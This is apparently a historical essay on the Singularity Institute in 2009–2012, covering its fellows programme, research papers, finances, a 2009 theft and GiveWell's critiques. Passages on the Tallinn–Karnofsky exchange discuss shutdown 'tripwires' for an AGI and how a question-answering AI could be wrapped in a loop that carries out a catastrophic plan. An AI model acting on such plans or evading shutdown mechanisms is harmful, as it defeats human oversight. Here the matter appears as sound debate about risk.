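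Holden Karnofsky of GiveWell interviewed Murray and others about the institute in February 2011. They told him that the programme cost about $15,000 a month and had almost paid for itself in donations. His notes are inconsistent about pay, with every fellow receiving $1,500 a month on top of room and board in one sentence, and only Murray and two others receiving it in the next. The second version is more likely, since Salamon's call had ruled out any stipend. It also fits the total better. The institute told applicants that a visitor cost it about $1,000 a month including flights, so $15,000 would cover three stipends and the expenses of about ten people, but only six people if everyone received a stipend.

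### Papers and talks

Staff produced most of the papers and talks on the institute's 2009 list, which Reinhart reprinted. Salamon spoke at a Santa Fe Institute conference on forecasting and gave two talks at the Summit, where Yudkowsky also spoke. In July Carl Shulman presented "Arms Control and Intelligence Explosions" at the European Conference on Computing and Philosophy. Salamon, Steve Rayhawk and three others presented a paper on forecasting AI at the same meeting.

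Shulman co-wrote two papers for the Asia-Pacific version of that conference in October: "Machine Ethics and Superintelligence" with Henrik Jonsson and "Which Consequentialism? Machine Ethics and Moral Divergence" with Nick Tarleton. Both were probably collaborations between staff and fellows. A Swedish software developer who spent five weeks at the house that summer recalled working on papers with Shulman and Tarleton. The list names only one author as a visiting fellow, Peter de Blanc, for "Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal Artificial Intelligence".

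In 2010 the European conference was again the main outlet. Sotala presented "From Mostly Harmless to Civilization-Threatening", on how an AGI might become dangerous. Shulman wrote "Superintelligence Does Not Imply Benevolence" with Joshua Fox, the supporter who later looked back on the Summit. De Blanc and Rayhawk were surveying the literature on AGI, but by February 2011 they had left the survey unfinished and turned to preparing demonstrations for a conference.

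De Blanc's paper is about an idealised agent that does not know what kind of world it is in. It considers every world that a computer program could describe and gives each one a probability. To judge an action *a*, it multiplies the probability of each possible world *h* by the value, or utility, of what would happen there, and adds up the results:

EU(*a*) = Σ P(*h*) × U(*a*, *h*)

There are infinitely many programs, so this sum has a definite value only if its terms shrink quickly enough. De Blanc proved that they don't if there is no limit to how good or bad an outcome can be. Longer programs usually get lower probabilities, and adding one bit to a program might halve its probability. But that bit can far more than double the number of happy lives in the world the program describes. De Blanc assumed that the probabilities do not fall faster than every rate that a computer could calculate.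 The largest number that a program of a given length can produce grows faster than any such rate. However many terms the agent adds, some later terms will therefore be too large to ignore. The sum never settles on a value, so the expected utility of every action is undefined and the agent has no basis for choosing between actions.

The obvious remedy is to put a limit on utility. Because probabilities add up to one, expected utility can then never exceed that limit. But an agent with such a limit will treat a large enough disaster as hardly worse than one half its size. Salamon's argument to Blume also multiplied a small probability by a huge number of lives. Her figures were finite, so the theorem does not refute her, but it shows that this way of reasoning cannot be extended indefinitely.

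The theorem is a real result on a question that matters for the design of an AI's goals. De Blanc had published a simpler version in 2007, two years before the fellows programme began, which is the clearest reason to doubt that the programme produced it.

### The Uncertain Future and the Persistent Problems Group

Two projects were meant to improve other people's reasoning. The first was The Uncertain Future, a website that helped visitors work out when they expected advanced AI. Rayhawk, Salamon, Thomas McCabe and Rolf Nelson started work on it in 2008, and Vassar wrote in his letter that the content and algorithms were complete. The site reached beta in December 2009, after summer fellows worked on it.

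People tend to answer a question like "Will there be AGI by 2050?" with a guess that may not fit their other beliefs. Users of the site instead answered questions about the separate factors, and the site combined their answers into a probability for each year. In an invented example, a user thinks there is a 60% chance that computers will be powerful enough by 2050. If they are, the user gives a 50% chance that someone will have worked out the software, and then a 90% chance that no war or other catastrophe will have stopped the work first. Multiplying these gives 27%. A user who had thought AGI by 2050 was more likely than not would have to change either that view or one of the three estimates. Each estimate has to assume that the earlier conditions are met, because a world with very powerful computers may also be one in which the software is easier to write.

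This is a good way to find contradictions, but it can't show which belief is wrong. Two people can each be consistent and still get 5% and 80%. The site made people's forecasts clearer, but nobody could check for decades whether it made them more accurate.

Vassar's second project, the Persistent Problems Group, might have avoided this difficulty. The institute's staff told Karnofsky that a panel of well-known experts would make sense of the research on popular but poorly understood subjects such as nutrition. The public would benefit, and the panel would demonstrate that "skill at making sense of the world" exists. In a comment on the notes, Murray added that he had understood the group would also do experiments. Promising young scientists would work for it full time, without having to teach or apply for grants.

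The idea made sense given Vassar's view that careful thinking is a general skill. If he was right, people with that skill should do well on subjects where others can check their answers, and success there would be a reason to trust them on AI. Nutrition is a difficult place to start, because trials are slow and experts disagree even about good evidence. In February 2011 the group still needed funding, and the staff did not know whether it would be part of the institute.

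### Where the fellows went

Blume gave up his doctorate. When Sotala interviewed him, he had no permanent job. He was working at Nelson's startup, which collected reviews of popular science books, and looking for a software developer job. He hoped to earn enough to feed and house two or three full-time interns. The Swedish developer returned to the house in the autumn of 2009 and found a software job in the Bay Area. He intended to give away part of his earnings. Another participant from that summer came back as a volunteer to work on academic papers. By 2011 de Blanc was a research fellow at the institute.

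Vassar wanted these results, but the programme may not have caused them. The institute chose people who already cared about existential risk and had often spent months on LessWrong, and they might well have given money, changed careers or written papers without visiting the house. Blume, for example, decided to leave Santa Barbara after his talk with Salamon, before he became a fellow. Some of the donors would probably have given anyway, which also weakens the claim that the programme nearly paid for itself. A fair test would compare the fellows with similar applicants whom the institute turned away or who could not come.

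The fellows' own reports are overwhelmingly favourable. One wrote that he had arrived guessing about AI risk and left "really understanding what was going on". But most of these reports appeared as comments under the institute's own calls for applicants, where people who had a bad time were less likely to write. A reader of the 2010 call asked for a defence of the claim that the institute could be confident of improving the far future at all. Another reader answered that the institute couldn't guarantee success, but that nobody else was taking the problem seriously. That is a reason for someone to work on the problem, but it doesn't show whether a house full of volunteers was a good way to do it.

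### The Rationality Boot Camp

The programme left the Santa Clara house at the end of November 2010 and ended in March 2011. A summer course replaced it, with the structure the house had lacked. Murray announced the course in *Rationality Boot Camp* (2011) as ten weeks of training, six days a week, with room, board and flights paid. Participants would meditate, learn to draw, and practise making requests they knew people would refuse. Some would finish the summer at the Burning Man festival in the Nevada desert. Murray also promised to run controlled comparisons of the exercises to find out which worked.

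Readers liked the aim but doubted the scale. One calculated that ten weeks at an army recruit's hours came to 660 hours of training, compared with 42 hours of classes in an ordinary college course. He or she advised trying a week first. The institute did hold a one-week course in Berkeley, the *Mini-camp on Rationality, Awesomeness, and Existential Risk* (2011), but it ended on 4 June, just days before the long course began.

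A participant described the opening sessions in *The first four days* (2011). In one of Salamon's games, each person guessed the answer to an obscure trivia question, heard the others' reasons and guessed again, to learn what changing one's mind feels like. The participant noticed moving too little towards other people's answers, which is useful to know, but added that the group had kept no proper records. In other, less convincing sessions, participants stared into each other's eyes for fifteen minutes and asked for free ice cream in Berkeley shops. The participant expected to gain more from living with ten other bright people than from the lessons.

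Salamon replied that it is hard to learn from an exercise while wondering whether it is silly, and advised trying each one wholeheartedly and judging it afterwards. This is good advice for a student, but it makes the course harder to evaluate, because a teacher can blame any failure on the student's attitude. She also said the institute was running the camp mostly to learn how to run such programmes. With about eleven people and patchy records, Murray's comparisons could have detected only very large effects. In 2012 a separate organisation, the Center for Applied Rationality, took over the teaching.

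Luke Muehlhauser taught the session on eye contact. He had written for LessWrong under the name lukeprog, joined the institute as an intern in April 2011, and became its executive director that November. By January 2012 Vassar had left to found MetaMed, a company that gave patients personalised medical advice. MetaMed was close to what he had wanted from the Persistent Problems Group, but was funded by customers instead of donors. He stayed on good terms with his old colleagues, and the Singularity Institute thanked him in its *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012) for his help with that year's Summit.

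## Budget, staff and the outside verdicts

The institute's income rose by about half under Vassar, from $631,794 in 2009 to $946,356 in 2011. It was still a very small charity, and the outsiders who examined it in those years disagreed about whether it deserved the money.

ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc* gives totals from the Form 990s for 2010 and 2011. Most of the earlier entries in this table come from Reinhart and are less complete.

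| Year | Income | Spending | Balance | Paid staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | – | about $72,000 on programmes | surplus of about $63,000 | Yudkowsky, on a research grant |
| 2006 | – | – | surplus | officers, now on salaries |
| 2007 | more than $323,000 | more than $101,000 | surplus | salaried officers |
| 2008 | – | more than in 2009 | deficit | salaried officers |
| 2009 | $631,794 | roughly $513,000 to $632,000 | surplus, before the theft | Yudkowsky and Vassar; Michael Anissimov and Amy Willey join |
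| 2010 | $914,898 | $644,669 | surplus of $270,229 | $201,200 to officers, no other wages |
| 2011 | $946,356 | $955,744 | deficit of $9,388 | $293,547 to officers, $27,083 to others |

The spending range for 2009 is an estimate. In an earlier draft of his analysis, *SIAI Fundraising* (2011), Reinhart wrote that the institute's assets would have grown that year if nobody had stolen from it. Its surplus before the theft was therefore probably no larger than the $118,803 it lost.

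Income jumped in 2006 because the institute gained large donors. Thiel's first challenge brought in $200,000 that winter, including the gifts he matched, and officers' pay rose sharply the same year. In 2008 the institute spent more than it received. Reinhart thought it was using up its 2007 surplus, which is plausible, since the OpenCog grant, the first summer interns and a 20% raise for Yudkowsky all came in 2008.

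By February 2011 the institute had four full-time employees. Yudkowsky earned about $80,000 a year, Vassar $60,000, chief operating officer Willey $50,000, and Salamon $36,000. These salaries were modest for the Bay Area. One of Reinhart's readers had heard programmers there advise against taking any job under $90,000. The staff told Karnofsky that the institute spent around $500,000 a year and had received $500,000 to $700,000 in the past year, including $250,000 from Thiel.

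Both totals are lower than those on the 2010 tax return, and the Summit probably explains most of the difference in spending. The Summit took in $158,891 that year and roughly covered its costs. Excluding it, the institute spent about $486,000, close to the staff's figure. Donations came to $756,002, somewhat more than the staff estimated.

By the staff's figures, the institute would have lost at least a third of its income if Thiel had stopped giving. The matching challenge that Tallinn and Evans ran from 21 December 2010 to 20 January 2011 made it a little less dependent on him. But donations fell by 12% in 2011 while spending rose by almost half. Total income still grew, because income from the Summit reached $282,134, or 30% of the total. According to MIRI's *Transparency and Financials*, it has had 4,488 donors since its founding, and the Thiel Foundation, Tallinn and Evans are among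 the ten who have given at least $500,000.

### The theft of 2009

Willey came to the institute as an intern in September 2009, and in November she discovered that someone had been stealing from it. The institute reported a loss of $118,803, nearly a fifth of the year's receipts. It made her chief compliance officer in December and chief operating officer the following April.

One Timelines entry quotes a statement that "a contractor" had misappropriated assets, while another attributes the theft to two former employees. The entries disagree about how many people took part as well as their job status, though a small organisation can easily blur the line between contractors and employees. Both entries are listed under 2009, when the institute found and reported the loss, but the money may have started to disappear earlier.

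The institute pressed criminal charges, partly to deter others, according to a comment under Reinhart's analysis. The case was still awaiting trial when Muehlhauser took over in November 2011. Timelines lists no court order.

After the theft, Willey consolidated the bank accounts, and three or four people checked them regularly. Board members could watch the accounts online, and they went through the transactions at their monthly meetings. Three recent major donors also joined Vassar and Yudkowsky on the board.

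One of Reinhart's readers called it "totally embarrassing" that an organisation devoted to reducing risks to humanity had not protected itself from a risk as ordinary as embezzlement. The reader added that the institute was promoting a way of thinking that was supposed to help with everyday goals as well. Embezzlement happens at well-run charities too, but the criticism hurts Vassar's case more than it would have hurt Emerson's, because Vassar's case relied on the institute's people being careful thinkers, and they had not thought carefully about its bank account.

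### Reinhart's case for giving

Reinhart knew about the theft but still judged the finances sound. He checked the returns and found one error of $70,179 and another of less than five dollars, but neither was missing money. The institute had run a surplus in every year but one, and had added programmes while spending less on its officers. He had already pledged to pay for someone's place at the rationality mini-camp, and he decided to give more.

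He worried most that the institute's reserves would not cover a year's spending. They rose to about eight months' worth by the end of 2010, then fell to about five by the end of 2011 because spending had grown so quickly. Officers' pay also rose by 46% in 2011, ending the decline that Reinhart had praised.

He suggested moving somewhere cheaper. In the comments on his earlier draft, one reader asked how Yudkowsky could tell donors that every dollar might decide humanity's future while he lived comfortably in one of the most expensive places in the world. Another replied that the donors and recruits were there too. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, had moved from Florida to San Francisco for the same reason and received millions in donations within a year or two. The institute's history supports this reply, because it found Thiel within a year of leaving Atlanta, and in 2010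 he gave more than the four salaries cost.

Reinhart recognised that tax returns can show that a charity spends its money carefully, but not whether its research is any good. Reinhart therefore asked how donors could verify the value of the institute's core research in the years to come.

### Karnofsky's doubts about the team

Karnofsky had been asking much the same thing for a year. In *Singularity Summit*, a short GiveWell post from June 2010, he wrote that AI carried "enormous risks and upsides" and that it was a shame so many people laughed at the subject, but he did not think that giving to the institute was a good way to help.

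He explained why in the February 2011 interview. He accepted that an unfriendly AI could end humanity and that a Friendly one would do immense good, but he saw little evidence that this team could bring about the good outcome. The well-known people who should have been able to judge its arguments mostly ignored them, and the experts he knew personally tended to share his doubts. He wanted to see the staff do something that many people had tried and few had managed, such as winning patents, selling a successful product or publishing important research. Their existing papers were in philosophy, and he questioned how relevant that was. He argued that if they had rare insight, they should be able to turn some of it into achievements outsiders could recognise.

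The staff replied that they had changed direction several times. Yudkowsky's programming language, Flare, might have impressed people, but he had decided that it solved the wrong problem. Karnofsky accepted this as a good reason to drop a project, but as an outsider he would still wait for results, since after eleven years the institute had little to show for any of its directions.

 

They also said that they were pushing to publish in academic journals. Less than a year later, Muehlhauser, the institute's new director, explained in *Video Q&A with Singularity Institute Executive Director* why it did not push harder. He said that journals could delay a paper by four months to two years, that reviewers disliked strange ideas, and that more people read Yudkowsky's blog posts anyway. He estimated that 30 to 40 papers were "just waiting to be written", with the conceptual work already done.

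Muehlhauser's complaints about journals are reasonable, but they do not answer Karnofsky's criticism, because Karnofsky would have learned a good deal from working papers that experts praised. Outsiders could not judge the 30 papers that the institute had not written. Karnofsky was willing to judge the people instead, but he needed some evidence of their ability.

### Whether secrecy excuses a thin record

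The staff were less sure about patents and products. They wanted Friendly AI to come before any other kind, and publishing knowledge that helped people build AGI could work against that. Karnofsky suggested they develop something harmless, such as speech recognition or translation software, which would bring in money and test their abilities. They disagreed, but said they were still discussing it.

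Translation research was less harmless than it looked, since in 2017 researchers at Google introduced the transformer, the design behind today's large language models, in a paper on machine translation. The institute was right that useful work on language could speed up AGI. But this excuse covers only discoveries that would help someone build a dangerous machine, not papers on why such a machine would be dangerous, which the institute wanted people to read. Muehlhauser made about the right distinction when he said he would love to see a technical textbook on Friendly AI, as long as it left out instructions for building dangerous systems.

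Secrecy also requires good security. One of Reinhart's readers said that stealing code is not much harder than stealing from a bank account. Others answered that the institute would guard an AI far more strictly than its money, and that it was not close to building one. If it was not close, theft was less of a concern, but the institute was also less likely to have many dangerous secrets to keep.

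### Tallinn's defence

The staff named Tallinn and Thiel as their most impressive supporters. Tallinn had spent several days around the Bay Area looking for someone who could refute the institute's ideas. He found nobody and became a donor. Karnofsky said that talking to Tallinn might change his mind, and the two spoke by phone in May 2011.

The edited transcript and emails in Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011) begin with the institute's research. Tallinn said that he knew only a limited amount about it, and that the institute's most important contribution by far was pointing out the problem. He wanted the institute to build tools such as "tripwires", hidden mechanisms that would shut down an AGI if it behaved unexpectedly. As a lifelong programmer, he vouched that the staff were very intelligent and understood the problems, and he thought they had enough money for what they were doing. His answers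 did little for the institute's case, because Karnofsky already took the problem seriously and wanted to know about the work.

Karnofsky compared making safety tools in 2011 to designing Facebook before the computer existed. Tallinn put the chance of people dying in an AGI disaster at 10% or more, and said that someone with a terminal disease looks for a cure even if the time is not ideal. He also compared the work to trying to defuse a bomb. Dario Amodei, now the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, was also on the call and replied that there might be no bomb, or that it might look so different from what they imagined that trying to defuse it would set it off. Tallinn answered that human intelligence had already transformed the planet, so anyone who thought the institute's work could not be useful had to prove it.

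Tallinn's comparison makes a good case for urgency, but a dying patient still has to choose between treatments, and needs a better reason to pick one than that others cannot prove it useless.

In the emails that followed, Karnofsky described an AI that would only answer questions. He compared it to Google Maps, which works out a route that the driver can change or ignore. A very powerful AI could do the same for any plan, predicting what would happen if people followed it and leaving the decision to them. If AGI arrived in this form, he argued, the main danger would come from the person using it, and research on Friendliness would make little difference.

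Tallinn agreed that such research would not help much by then, though it might make a Friendly AI more likely to come first. But he did not expect the arrangement to last. Someone could write a simple program that kept asking the AI for the best next step and carried it out. If the program's goal was to reduce the oxygen in the atmosphere, the AI would supply the plan without having any goal of its own. He also thought it was easier to reach great power by letting an AI improve itself than by working out the whole design by hand.

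Karnofsky pointed to chess, where people had written the winning methods instead of leaving a program to discover them from the rules. That example is now out of date, because DeepMind's AlphaZero learned to play chess at a superhuman level in 2017 by playing against itself. His stronger point was that a chess program can practise in a perfect simulation of the game, while nobody has a perfect simulation of the real world.

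### The 2012 essay and Muehlhauser's admission

In *Thoughts on the singularity institute (SI)*, published in May 2012, Karnofsky (2012) explained in full why GiveWell did not recommend the institute. He thought that its claims about its work were wrong and poorly argued, that the work might make a disaster more likely, and that its staff might not be suited to the task.

Much of the discussion in the comments under *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* was about AI that serves only as a tool. Yudkowsky objected that a safe tool is not much easier to design than a safe agent, a system that acts on its own, even if it sounds easier in English. He did not claim that every advanced tool is really an agent. A systems administrator supported Tallinn's point from experience. When a program answered a question reliably, he gave it the power to act on the answer, because he didn't want it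 to keep interrupting him. People will probably treat a useful AI the same way, so Karnofsky's design is safe only while its users choose not to let it act on its answers.

The running of the institute was much less disputed. After reading a draft of the essay, Muehlhauser told Karnofsky that his complaints were either correct, "especially re: past organizational competence", or ones the institute had never clearly answered in writing. Karnofsky counted this response in the institute's favour.

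Muehlhauser wrote in the comments that his predecessors seemed to have "tested every method except the method of trying". When he became director and phoned the institute's advisors, most told him that nobody there had ever asked for their advice. He had no management experience, so he read what experts recommended, consulted people who had solved the same problem, and did what they said. He recommended *Nonprofit Kit for Dummies*. As an intern in 2011, eleven years after the institute's founding, he had already spent over a hundred hours on its first strategic plan.

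Yudkowsky said that the improvements had required more money than the institute used to have. Muehlhauser disagreed, because many of them had cost very little, less than Goertzel's AGI research or the Berkeley apartments that the institute had rented for later fellows. Yudkowsky then clarified, "I didn't have the ability to run this organization," and added that the people he had hoped would run it while he worked on other things had not succeeded either. He named nobody, but Emerson and Vassar had held the top job from 2004 to 2011.

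Another commenter recalled offering to help run the institute and being told that they were "too competent" for that and should start a business instead. The fellows' points system gave no credit for improving the organisation. Someone who had watched several other charities grow up offered a fair defence of the people involved, saying that all this was normal and that small groups of enthusiasts often take years to learn such things.

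### Whether a tiny chance is enough

Some supporters thought the team's record hardly mattered, because even a tiny chance of saving humanity would make a gift worthwhile, much as Salamon had argued to Blume. Karnofsky called this Pascal's Mugging, after a thought experiment in which a stranger promises an astronomical reward in return for your money. The promise is almost certainly false, but if you multiply the reward by its probability, a big enough reward would still justify paying.

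Nick Beckstead argued in the comments on the 2010 post that small chances can be worth acting on. For example, it can be reasonable to vote in an American swing state, even though a voter there has perhaps a one-in-ten-million chance of deciding a presidential election. Beckstead thought it plausible that a lifetime of well-chosen donations could reduce the risk to humanity by more than one in a billion, and that this would be worth paying for.

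Karnofsky was willing to act on small probabilities if he trusted the figure, and would pay to prevent a one-in-a-billion chance of a billion deaths. But he had no basis for estimating the institute's chance of success, and could not say that it was above even an extremely low threshold. He was right to distinguish the two cases, because a voter can use past elections to estimate roughly how often the result is close, while a donor had nothing comparable for Friendly AI and could only look at the team and what it had done. The institute's staff agreed in the 2011 interview that a tiny chance was not enough. They said that other people might argue otherwise on their behalf, but that they did not.

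They also told Karnofsky that they had no immediate plans for more money, though a full project to build Friendly AI might one day cost several million dollars a year. By January 2012 they were implying that they could use more, but according to Karnofsky they had shown no interest in explaining how. Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker he later led, eventually gave MIRI a grant that mainly reflected the judgement of three people, including him and Beckstead.

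MIRI's current history of itself has two entries for the years from 2006 to 2012, one on Yudkowsky's essays and LessWrong and the other on the Singularity Summit. OpenCog, the visiting fellows, Emerson, Goertzel and Vassar do not appear.
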